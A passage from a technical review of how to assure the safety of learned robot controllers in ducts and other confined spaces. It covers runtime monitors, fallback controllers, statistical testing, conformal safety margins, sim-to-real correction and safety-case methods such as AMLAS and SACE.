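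if d ≥ T·V, drive at any speed v between 0 and V; otherwise stop

With V = 28 cm/s and T = 0.5 seconds, the robot must stop when d is below 14 cm, which is also the radius of Phan's safety disk. The proof that d never drops below zero assumes that the distance shrinks at exactly the commanded speed and that no check comes late. A sandbox for this robot would compare the measured change in distance with v times the elapsed time. If the robot has slid on dust, the two differ and the sandbox applies the brakes. The sandbox detects the slide only after it happens, so the safety margin has to cover whatever can happen within one period.

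The full model describes a vehicle that accelerates and follows curves. Software tools turn the proof into machine code and produce a chain of further proofs that the code matches the model. Another proof establishes liveness, meaning that the vehicle can always reach its next waypoint. In simulation, aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often than gentle ones, so engineers have to trade off speed against how often the proof applies.

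The guarantee has two limits for a robot with few sensors. It requires perfect sensing, and it defines safety as staying close to a given path at a permitted speed. The robot avoids collisions only if the path itself is collision-free, and nobody can supply such a path in advance for an unmapped duct.

Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, tried to take a sandbox from simulation to a real off-road vehicle. They proved that in every safe state short of the waypoint the vehicle has at least one safe action, and that safe actions keep it in safe states. The proof took several months of work. Their first definition of a safe state was so strict that it rejected too many of the planner's waypoints, so they had to relax it and redo the proof.

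In a simple simulator, an early neural network reached over 99% of the achievable waypoints, but the real vehicle responded to commands more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. After the researchers retrained the network in a more realistic simulator, the team that tested it reported that it drove well. The researchers could not adapt the sandbox in the same way, because its proof still modeled the vehicle as a point on flat ground that steers instantly, so the real vehicle had no verified protection. An engineer should therefore compare the model in the proof with recordings from the real robot before spending months on the proof.

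### Monitoring confidence in the assumptions

A robot cannot check some assumptions with a simple comparison, because it cannot measure the true value. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes monitors that estimate the probability that an assumption holds. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipeline on the sea floor. The vehicle's safety proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its distance errors stay within a bound. Particles in the water can push the distance errors past that bound, and a strong current can make the vehicle respond differently from the model.

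Which assumptions matter depends on whether the sonar detects an obstacle. If it doesn't, the vehicle relies on the sonar not having missed one, and if it does, the vehicle relies on the measured distance. The researchers combine these assumptions in a logical formula, but the printed version swaps two of them. A monitor built from it would ignore the possibility of a missed obstacle exactly when the sonar reports none, which shows that monitors need checking as carefully as the controllers they supervise.

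A follow-up paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), combines two monitors on such a vehicle. One estimates whether the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers, and the other tests whether recent observations fit the model. The paper scores each monitor by the chance that it gives a safe case higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Separately, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66. Multiplying their outputs scored 0.82, hardly better than the stronger monitor alone. Another method scored 0.92, but it has to learn from recordings of both monitors together.

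In its worst range, the product of the monitors' confidence values also overstated the chance of safety by an average of 18 percentage points. Squaring the product removed the overstatement but made the estimates less accurate overall. For example, if two monitors each report 0.9, their product is 0.81, and squaring it gives 0.66. A robot that hands over control below 0.7 would therefore stop only if the product were squared.

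Ruchkin and colleagues do not specify how the robot should react when confidence drops. The right reaction depends on the cause. A duct robot might slow down if dust is spoiling its readings, but a drone that no longer responds to its commands as expected should probably leave while it still can.

### Checking a certificate during operation

A barrier function can be a neural network, and verifying it for every possible state may take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it during operation, and only for the states that the system could reach soon. Their monitor uses the present state and the known limits on the actions to calculate a region that contains every state reachable within a chosen time. If this region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks whether the barrier function is valid where the function's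 boundary crosses the region. If it isn't, a fallback controller can take over.

In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with a new action every 0.1 seconds, the live monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. A verification tool had failed to check one barrier network, with eight layers of 16 neurons, within two hours.

A monitor that looks further ahead detects more faults and gives more warnings. With a barrier network that the verification tool had already rejected, the monitor gave a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of these warnings concern states that the satellite would never have entered. In a duct, each such warning could make the robot stop needlessly.

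The guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and an average of 16 milliseconds does not show this. The monitor also receives the satellite's full state, whereas on a robot with few sensors it would have to start from every state consistent with the readings. In a narrow duct, the resulting region would reach a wall almost at once. Henzinger and colleagues add that a system already close to the boundary may leave the safe set before the fallback controller can act.

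### When the monitor and the policy share their sensors

The main objection to monitors on such robots is that they often use the same poor sensors as the policy, so aliasing affects both. If a table leg could stand between two beams, the monitor must either risk a collision or forbid the movement. Phan's rule takes the cautious option for every corner that could fit into a gap.

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the policy is still useful, because many failures involve hazards that those sensors detect. The 752 Turtlebot policies with a collision fault could drive forward even when a beam had detected the obstacle, and a simple rule on that beam would have stopped them. For hazards that the sensors miss, engineers have to change something other than the software.

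#### An independent sensor

Designers can give the monitor its own sensor, preferably one that works by a different physical principle. Ultrasound, for example, can detect the glass and matte black surfaces that a laser scanner misses. The second sensor helps most if the two rarely fail at the same time. If each misses 5% of obstacles independently, both miss only 0.25%. But if dust causes four fifths of each sensor's misses and blinds both at once, both miss at least 4%, so the second sensor adds very little. Designers should therefore test the second sensor in the dust, smoke or water that impairs the first.

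#### Contact sensing

A whisker or bumper detects any table leg that touches it, however thin. The robot must then stop within the length of the whisker or the travel of the bumper. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², a whisker that reaches 10 cm ahead allows a speed of about 35 cm/s. A bumper with 1 cm of travel allows only about 5 cm/s. If the bumper triggers the brakes directly, with a delay of 0.02 seconds, the limit rises to about 16 cm/s. Contact sensors do not detect a drop in the floor, and they cover only the sides of the robot where they are mounted.

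#### Bodies that tolerate collisions

Engineers can also build the robot so that light contact does no harm, and then limit the speed at which it may touch the wall instead of forbidding contact. This suits a robot with few sensors, because it can check its own speed without knowing where the wall is. A half-kilogram drone moving at 1 metre per second has 0.25 joules of kinetic energy. If padding stops it over 1 cm, the average force is 25 newtons, and halving the speed cuts that to about 6 newtons.

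Padding reduces clearance, however. An 18 cm drone centered in a 35 cm duct has 8.5 cm of clearance on each side, and a cage that adds 3 cm per side would reduce that to 5.5 cm. Engineers also have to show that the duct's lining can withstand the contact. The drone needs enough control to avoid falling after it bounces off a wall.

#### Lower speed

Slowing down shortens both the stopping distance and the distance covered between checks. In Phan's method, slowing to 10 cm/s also reduces the minimum length of obstacle edges from 62 cm to about 22 cm. But no speed is low enough if the robot's body already fills the space where a hidden corner could be. Flying slowly can also make a drone less steady in the air it has disturbed, so a drone needs a minimum speed as well as a maximum.

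### Choosing a fallback controller

A certified protective stop reliably halts a robot, but the stopped robot can still be dangerous, so the right fallback depends on the robot and the space around it.

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay | A robot that rests safely | On slopes, in water, in a passage others need |
| Hover | Battery charge and a steady position estimate | Near walls, or if help takes too long |
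| Back out along the known path | A rear sensor or a reliable record of the route | After drift, or if the route has closed or a cable has snagged |
| Creep forward until contact | A contact sensor and surfaces that tolerate touch | At drops and fragile linings |

A robot with few sensors has good reason to retreat along the path it came by. Its body has already passed through that space, which is better evidence that the space is free than a few range readings. This evidence weakens as time passes and the position estimate drifts, so it is strongest for the last metre or two. The robot could therefore back up a short distance to the last place where its readings were normal before deciding whether to leave altogether.

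The switching rule has to reserve the energy that the fallback controller will use. A drone that needs 100 watts to fly and retreats at half a metre per second uses 200 joules per metre, so it needs 10,000 joules, or about 2.8 watt-hours, to get out from 50 metres inside a duct. The rule should start the retreat while the battery still holds that amount, plus the energy that the policy could use before the next check and a margin for errors in the distance estimate. A rule that monitors only the distance to the walls could let the drone run out of charge inside the duct.

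Engineers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If the fallback controller backs the robot away from an obstacle and returns control as soon as the alarm ends, a policy without memory may drive back to the same place. The robot can repeat this loop until its battery is empty without breaking a safety rule. Requiring a larger clearance before returning control only makes the loop longer. To end it, the robot has to count the alarms along each stretch of duct and, after a set number, abandon that route or leave the duct.

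## Statistical evidence from simulation and trials

A duct robot with a monitor and a fallback controller can still fail in ways that nobody modelled. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by running the whole robot many times and counting the failures. The count supports a claim about probability, which is weaker than a worst-case proof, and it can miss many possible failures. For example, most of the Turtlebot policies with high success rates in training could still drive into an obstacle.

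### What a series of successes shows

Suppose each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a robot with failure rate p would probably have failed at least once, so engineers can rule out that rate and every higher one with 95% confidence. The limit is the value of p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

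For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the zero-failure rule:

no failures in n runs: p is below about 3/n

At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. At ten minutes per run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours. Small tests provide little evidence. The four-legged robot in the narrow tunnels made ten runs per tunnel, and even ten successes would have ruled out only failure rates above 26%.

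A 95% confidence level means that a robot that fails more often than the limit allows has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is easy to misread as the chance that a particular robot meets the limit. If a team tests 20 policies that all exceed the limit and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one gets through can be as high as 64%.

A single failure raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need about 473 runs to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. They should fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the robot seem safer than it is. If they retrain the policy after a failure, the count restarts from zero because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

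### A thousand runs in one duct

The rule assumes that runs are independent, but runs in the same duct usually aren't. Suppose one duct in 20 contains a bracket that the robot always hits, and engineers send the robot through one randomly chosen duct 1,000 times. There is a 95% chance that the duct has no bracket, so the robot may well succeed every time. The engineers would then use the rule to put the failure rate below 0.3%, even though the robot has a 5% chance of hitting a bracket in a new duct. If they had instead made one run in each of 59 randomly chosen ducts, the chance that none of them had a bracket would have been just under 5%.

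The unit of evidence here is therefore the duct. It could also be the building, if one installer fitted the same brackets throughout. A common formula gives a rough idea of how much repeated runs are worth:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per duct and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same duct. For 1,000 runs spread evenly over 20 ducts, m is 50. If ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 170 independent runs, and if ρ is 0.5, to only 39. If all runs in the same duct have the same outcome, they are equivalent to 20. Repeated runs in a duct still help to measure effects that vary from run to run, such as wheel slip.

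A claim about new ducts also needs a stated population, for example all ventilation ducts between 35 and 60 cm wide in one group of hospitals, and a random sample from it. The claim is then

P(failure in a new duct from the same population) ≤ δ

The success rate is an average over the population of ducts. Suppose the robot succeeds in 99% of straight ducts and 60% of ducts with tight bends, and one duct in ten has tight bends. It succeeds in about 95% of ducts overall, but an operator who buys it for ducts with tight bends will see it fail in 40% of them. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), whose method predicts where moving objects will be, states the same limit on its guarantee, which holds on average over trajectories but not necessarily for a particular scene.

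### Calibrating a safety margin on sample ducts

Engineers can use a random sample to set a safety margin as well as to test one. Conformal prediction is a way to set the margin without modeling how the errors arise. Suppose a drone estimates where the obstacles in a duct are, and engineers test it in 19 randomly chosen ducts. For each duct, they record the largest distance by which any real obstacle extended beyond its estimated position. Enlarging every estimated obstacle in that duct by this distance would have covered all the real ones. The three largest of the 19 distances are 4.3, 5.2 and 9.0 cm.

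A new duct from the same population will produce a 20th number. Before anyone measures it, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the original numbers is therefore at least 18/20. Enlarging obstacles by 5.2 cm covers all the obstacles in a new duct with a probability of at least 90%. In general, for N ducts and an allowed failure probability ε, the margin is the number at position

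k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

For 95%, k is 19 and the margin grows to 9.0 cm. For 99%, k is 20, which is more than the 19 measurements available, so no finite margin is sufficient. The engineers would need measurements from at least 99 ducts.

The drone may not fit between obstacles once they are enlarged by the safety margin. The 18 cm drone in a 35 cm duct has 8.5 cm of clearance on each side. A margin of 5.2 cm, which gives a 90% guarantee, reduces that clearance to 3.3 cm. The 9.0 cm margin needed for a stronger guarantee closes the duct completely.

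The 90% also averages over all the samples of 19 ducts that the engineers might have drawn. An unlucky sample with few difficult ducts gives too small a margin. The chance that the 18th smallest number covers less than a fraction x of all ducts is

19x¹⁸ − 18x¹⁹

which is 5% when x is about 0.77. So with 95% confidence in their one sample, the engineers can claim only that the margin covers 77% of ducts. If they used the largest of N numbers instead, this chance would be xᴺ, the same expression as in the zero-failure rule. They would then need 29 ducts to claim 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

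### *Perceive With Confidence* and its successors

*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) applied this method to robots that detect obstacles with a pretrained neural network. The researchers measured the network's errors in 400 simulated rooms, treating each room as one data point, and calculated how far to enlarge the obstacles it reported. They used the stronger kind of guarantee, which holds for the particular set of rooms sampled. If the planner avoids the enlarged obstacles, the chance of an unsafe run in a new room stays below the chosen level.

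The enlargement was between 0.73 and 0.75 metres. The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms, which by the zero-failure rule supports a collision rate below 3%. It failed in 3 of 30 real rooms, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%. The comparison system collided in half of those real rooms. If the simulated and real rooms had been equally difficult, there would have been only about a 1% chance of all three failures occurring in real rooms, so the simulated rooms were probably easier.

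Adding a margin of about 0.75 metres to the obstacles on each side of a passage 1.8 metres wide leaves only about 0.3 metres free. That margin is wider than most of the ducts described earlier. The calculation is still useful before a duct robot flies, because it shows whether the sensors are accurate enough for the margin to leave a way through.

Calibration must also account for how the margin changes the robot's path. A robot that adds a margin around obstacles takes different routes, so it views the room from positions that the calibration runs may not have included. Mei, Dixit and colleagues extended the work in a journal version, *Perceive with confidence* (2025), which uses a margin robust to this shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with the related case of several robots or vehicles that react to one another. It recalibrates on new runs, redeploys the controller and repeats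 until the margin settles.

Other successors combine calibration with methods from earlier sections. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the same type of guarantee for perception and adds a controller meant to keep a safe action available. In a 2025 preprint described by the University of Florida, Geng, Waite and colleagues pass conformal bounds on perception errors to a reachability analysis. Their bounds depend on the robot's state, so poor readings in one place need not widen the margin everywhere. *Predictive Semantic Safety* also varies the margin, but it treats the entire area as occupied if a required prediction is missing, which would strand a drone in a dusty pipe.

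### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare, so engineers also search for failures deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, reinforcement learning trains a second policy to choose disturbances that make the robot fail. This policy earns more reward for likelier disturbances and loses reward if a run ends without a collision, especially if the robot never came close to one.

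Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random noise, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs with noise chosen by adaptive stress testing.

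The researchers also tested a second search method, which trains a network to generate noise patterns. It repeatedly keeps the 30% of patterns that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle and retrains on those. This produced collisions in nine of 300 runs. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and the other five were the planner's fault. The method found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied, and the noise that caused them was more likely to occur. Adaptive stress testing tended to find variations on one pattern, so engineers who fix that fault could easily leave others in place.

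The 2,000 random runs support only an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate for this manoeuvre and noise. The 94.6% shows how good the search was at finding collisions, not how often they would occur. The 0.15% bound does not apply directly to the road, because Warner and colleagues set the noise at the maximum a sensor specification would allow instead of measuring a real sensor.

#### Turning a search into a rate

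Importance sampling can recover a failure rate from deliberately difficult tests. Engineers choose test conditions x with probability q(x), although they occur in real use with probability p(x), and weight each failure to correct for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs

Suppose heavy dust occurs in one run in 1,000, and the robot fails in half of the dusty runs and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show no failures. If engineers instead make half of the 1,000 runs dusty, and 250 of them fail, each failure is weighted by dust's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the test, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 250 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.05%. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) also distinguishes the failure rate under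 natural conditions from the rate under the test's own sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this kind of sampling to assess which starting states are safe.

The weights are only as accurate as the assumed frequency of each condition. If heavy dust is ten times as common as assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also leaves out failures caused by conditions that the tests never sample, such as water on the duct floor.

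Another method, subset simulation, estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages. If one run in ten comes within 5 cm of the wall, one in ten of those comes within 2 cm, and one in ten of those touches it, the contact rate is 0.1%. Each stage starts from the most dangerous runs of the previous one, so testers don't have to wait for a one-in-a-thousand event. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test self-driving vehicles, practitioners said that they already used similar techniques but struggled when a scenario had many variables. A duct also has many variables, including bends, brackets, dust and moving air.

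### Checking recorded runs against timed rules

So far a run has either failed or succeeded, but engineers may also care about how it unfolded. A robot that spends a minute scraping along a wall before reaching its goal hasn't done well. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, check recordings against rules with time limits, without access to the policy itself. A regulator could therefore use the method on a robot whose maker keeps the software secret. One of their rules for a TurtleBot3 is

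always (distance < 0.5 m → within 50 steps, distance ≥ 0.5 m)

Whenever the robot comes within half a metre of an obstacle, it must be half a metre away again within 50 time steps. Each moment in a recorded run gets a score for how much the robot kept or broke this rule, and the run's overall score is the worst of these. For example, if the robot came within 30 cm of an obstacle and got no further than 45 cm away in the next 50 steps, it missed the required distance by 5 cm, so that moment scores −0.05.

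The researchers tested a racing-game driver and a simulated TurtleBot3 with 24 laser readings across its front half. They checked the first policies, changed the rewards to discourage the violations they found, and trained the policies further.

| Rule | Runs that kept it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Game: return to the track in time | 8% | 99% |
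| Game: don't accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: don't linger near obstacles | 45% | 67% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 43.8 percentage points, but it counts the rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points instead of 27. The corrected average is 39.5 points. The abstract attributes a 27% improvement to tests on the real robot, but for those tests the paper shows pictures of smoother paths and gives no success counts. The gain in simulation is exactly 27 points. The robot also turned more often in reality than in simulation.

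Part of the gain may have come from extra training rather than the rules. Sakano and colleagues describe the first robot policy as under-trained, and the second had a few hundred more training episodes as well as a new reward. Testing a policy with the extra training and the old reward would have separated the two effects. The worst cases improved less than the averages. After retraining, the game driver returned to the track in time in 99% of runs, but its worst violation was as severe as before.

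The rules need rewriting for a confined space. In a duct less than a metre wide, the robot is always within half a metre of a wall, so it would break the rule against lingering that close on every run. Testers also need to measure distances independently of the robot's own sensors, which can miss a table leg that sits between two beams. Otherwise, a run that brushed the leg may receive a good score. Sakano and colleagues do not address rare events or the choice of test conditions, so their percentages describe only the runs they recorded.

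### What simulators leave out

Most of the runs described so far were in simulators, which differ from real ducts in ways that matter more when the walls are close.

| Effect | Common simplification | What can happen in a duct |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid walls and a single friction value | Dust changes the grip from one metre to the next, soft linings give way, and a trailing cable drags at every bend |
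| Airflow | Still air, or a push that depends only on position | Air rebounds off the walls and keeps circulating after the drone has moved |
| Sensing | True distance plus random noise | Dust looks like a wall, glass gives a laser no reading, and repeated readings repeat the same error |

Leaving an effect out of a simulation can reverse the result. The drone policy that Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza trained without disturbed air hit the pipe wall every time. Simulating sensor error as random noise is also misleading, though less obviously, because a robot can average out random noise but not the repeated errors of a real sensor.

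Failures found in a simulator often do not occur on the real system, according to *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026). Its method uses a few real results to correct the simulator's predictions of where failures lie, then uses the corrected predictions to choose the next real tests. On driving, robot-arm and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods did.

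### Correcting a simulated estimate with real trials

A few real trials can also correct a success rate measured in simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation. The average difference within the pairs shows how far off the simulator is:

estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

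Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated ducts. The engineers pick 50 of these at random and repeat them in real ducts. In those 50, the robot succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times in reality. The correction is therefore −10 percentage points, and the estimated real success rate is 82%.

This estimate is more precise when the simulated and real robots fail in the same ducts. If the robot succeeds only in simulation in six of the 50 ducts and only in reality in one, the differences between paired results have a variance of 0.13, compared with 0.16 for the real results alone. The 50 pairs and 1,000 simulations together are then about as precise as 60 real trials, ten more than the engineers ran. Running more simulations would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

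Badithela and colleagues measured similar savings. They tested two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired trials at a time. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For the other, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. But a small change to the second policy's test, limiting it to three easier starting positions, lowered the correlation to about −0.05, and the same simulator then saved no trials.

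To make the simulation match reality, they had also scanned the room, copied the camera positions, adjusted the lighting and averaged many simulated runs for each real one. Even so, they describe predicting the outcome of an individual real trial as extremely difficult. Simulators are better at ranking policies or conditions, and are commonly used for this, but a ranking doesn't give a failure rate. These tests used a robot arm at a table, and comparable figures for drones in disturbed, dusty air would require separate paired trials.

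The correction helps little when failure rates are very low. If 50 paired trials show no failure in simulation or reality, the engineers still cannot rule out that the real robot fails in up to 6% of ducts where the simulated one succeeds. A million simulations without a failure would not change that figure. To show in this way that the real robot's failure rate is at most 0.1%, they would still need about 3,000 real trials.

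### When future ducts differ from the sample

All these calculations assume that future ducts come from the same population as the sample. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) criticises guarantees that rely on a single known distribution because they lose validity in varied and uncertain surroundings. The assumption can fail because engineers tend to test in ducts that are easy to reach, while operators tend to send robots where something is already wrong.

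A simple bound shows the damage. Let p be the failure rate in ducts like the sample, and let a fraction w of future ducts be of some other kind, in which the robot might always fail. Then

failure rate ≤ (1 − w)p + w

If p is 1% and w is 5%, the failure rate could be nearly 6%. Even if further testing reduced p to zero, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%.

A wider margin can preserve the guarantee under some changes. In the example with 19 ducts, suppose dustier air adds up to 2 cm to every error. Raising the margin from 5.2 to 7.2 cm restores the 90% guarantee and leaves the drone 1.3 cm on each side. If instead up to 5% of ducts may be completely different, the engineers need the 95% margin to guarantee 90%. That margin is 9.0 cm, which is too wide for the drone to pass through the duct.

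*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tested such enlarged margins on a simulated vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The tests used ten sets of conditions, increasingly different from the original ones, and aimed for 90% coverage. When the vehicle planned its path only once, a margin calibrated on the original conditions led to frequent safety violations. Generating new calibration data to match the observed conditions was not enough on its own. With an additional margin for the remaining mismatch, the vehicle was almost always safe, and coverage reached the 90% target in all ten sets. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions, even where the obstacles moved outside their predicted regions.

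The additional margin depends on the size of the change, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge nobody can know without prior knowledge. They estimate the change from a few runs in the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions already tested. Their method also needs a measurable quantity that tracks the change, such as the obstacles' sideways speed in their tests. A duct robot could use the duct's width or the amount of dust in the air, but neither would indicate a new type of bracket.

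Engineers can look for such differences before relying on the old results in a new building, but the zero-failure rule applies to this search too. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the building's many ducts are of a different kind, they would have to inspect 59 randomly chosen ducts and find none of a different kind.

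## Safety cases, standards and law

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. For example, a hospital that wants a robot to inspect its ventilation ducts might have a proof about the robot's neural network, a monitor and 300 successful runs. None of these is enough on its own to show that the robot is safe enough to use, so the safety case has to explain how they support that conclusion together.

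### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has five parts:

- The claim states what is safe and to what degree, for example that at most one run in 100 ends with the robot stuck.
- The operating domain states the conditions under which the claim holds, such as the width of the duct and the number of bends.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting it into smaller claims until engineers can support each one directly.
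- The evidence consists of proofs, test results, analyses and inspection records.
- The doubts are reasons why the claim might be false despite the evidence. Engineers often call them defeaters.

For example, the evidence for that claim could be 300 runs without a jam, each in a different duct. The argument has to include the assumption that the ducts were a random sample, and one doubt would be that the technicians may have picked ducts close to an access hatch. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence beneath it.

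### A method for the whole robot

The University of York publishes two methods for building such cases. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, deal with the whole system. Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split it into a claim about operation inside the stated conditions and another about operation outside them. The method has eight stages, which for a duct robot could look like this:

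1. **Operating context.** Engineers state what the robot may do by itself, describe its operating domain and list scenarios, such as a bend next to a side opening.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** They work out which of the robot's decisions could cause harm, such as entering an opening that it does not fit through.
3. **Safe operating concept.** They specify how the robot must behave to control these hazards, for example by staying slow enough to stop within the distance it can see.
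4. **Safety requirements.** They turn this concept into requirements for the robot and its subsystems.
5. **Design.** They justify the design at each level of detail.
6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for failures that the design could introduce, and add protection against them.
7. **Operation outside the context.** They show that the robot recognises the edge of its operating domain, crosses it safely and keeps the risk low beyond it.
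8. **Verification.** They choose, justify and carry out the tests and analyses. The version of July 2026 mainly revises this stage.

The seventh stage is probably the hardest for a robot with few sensors. The drone that could not distinguish a thick layer of debris on one wall from two harmless thin layers would not recognise that it had left its operating domain. Its engineers would have to show that it is safe in both situations, or have someone inspect the duct first.

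Each stage also contributes to the argument. For example, engineers list the hazards and argue that the list is complete enough. The method does not define "sufficiently safe", so the hospital and the robot's maker have to agree on an acceptable jam rate themselves, perhaps by comparing the robot with the current way of inspecting ducts. The method also does not cover managing safety after deployment or teams of cooperating robots.

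### A method for the learned part

The older York method, AMLAS, covers only the machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out six stages designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), adapts these stages to policies that learn by trial and error.

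| Stage | What engineers do | What changes for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned part must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into something measurable, such as how closely a detected outline must fit a pedestrian | Requirements concern whole sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the system |
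| 3. Data | Collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data for training and testing | Plans for training, testing and verification replace fixed data sets, and any simulator must match real use |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, test it and record the design choices | The record includes the reward formula |
| 5. Verification | Check the finished model independently of its developers | Tests target dangerous situations and measure more than reward |
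| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and log errors | The log covers sequences of states, because a mistake may start many steps before the harm |

The AMLAS process takes a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence that the process produces. Developers can also use SCSC-153B, guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which links its objectives to those of AMLAS and adds information on reinforcement learning.

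### The method on a simulated vehicle

Imrie and colleagues tried their version on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. Its policy receives 48 range readings in 16 directions: 16 for the target, 16 for obstacles and 16 for unsafe zones that could damage the goods. The developers tested the trained policy in 1,000 runs with objects in random places. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers had not seen, made 500 more random runs and 250 that started 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 runs to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle, which it checked with a program.

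| | Required | Developers' test | Random runs | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two of the three requirements near the obstacle, so the researchers recommend returning to the third stage and revising the plans. The second set of random runs mostly repeated the developers' test. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* calls for test data that differ from the training data and cover the operating scenarios. New random layouts differ from the training data but may include few awkward starts.

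The numbers are weaker evidence than a simple pass or fail suggests. With 60.2% success in 1,000 runs, the developers can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 58%. The 57.6% result does not clearly show failure, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would score that low or lower in about a quarter of such tests. The requirement for unsafe zones applies to each run, so an average of 15.5 steps does not show that every run stayed within 20.

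Two of the printed formulas are also wrong. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so hitting the obstacle would add 10 points to the vehicle's reward. The property that should require the vehicle to reach its target in 60% of runs instead requires it to collide in 60%. These are probably misprints, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to check which formulas the software used.

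### Leaving the policy without a safety duty

The conventional way to assure a machine is to give the learned policy no safety duty. A separate safety function stops the machine when something gets too close, and engineers rate how reliably that function works. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. Level d corresponds to an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard also sets requirements for the function's structure, self-checks and software. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires level d for detecting people.

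This is the Simplex idea with rated hardware. According to the AMLAS guidance, if parts that do not learn provide backup, engineers may have to show less about the learned part. For nuclear work, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends using proven technology and limiting safety claims about autonomy to the autonomous parts.

Testing alone could hardly show that a learned policy meets performance level d. The zero-failure rule would require about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years of continuous driving. But a performance level covers only failures of the safety function, such as a broken wire, and not obstacles that a working scanner cannot detect, such as a clear sheet of glass.

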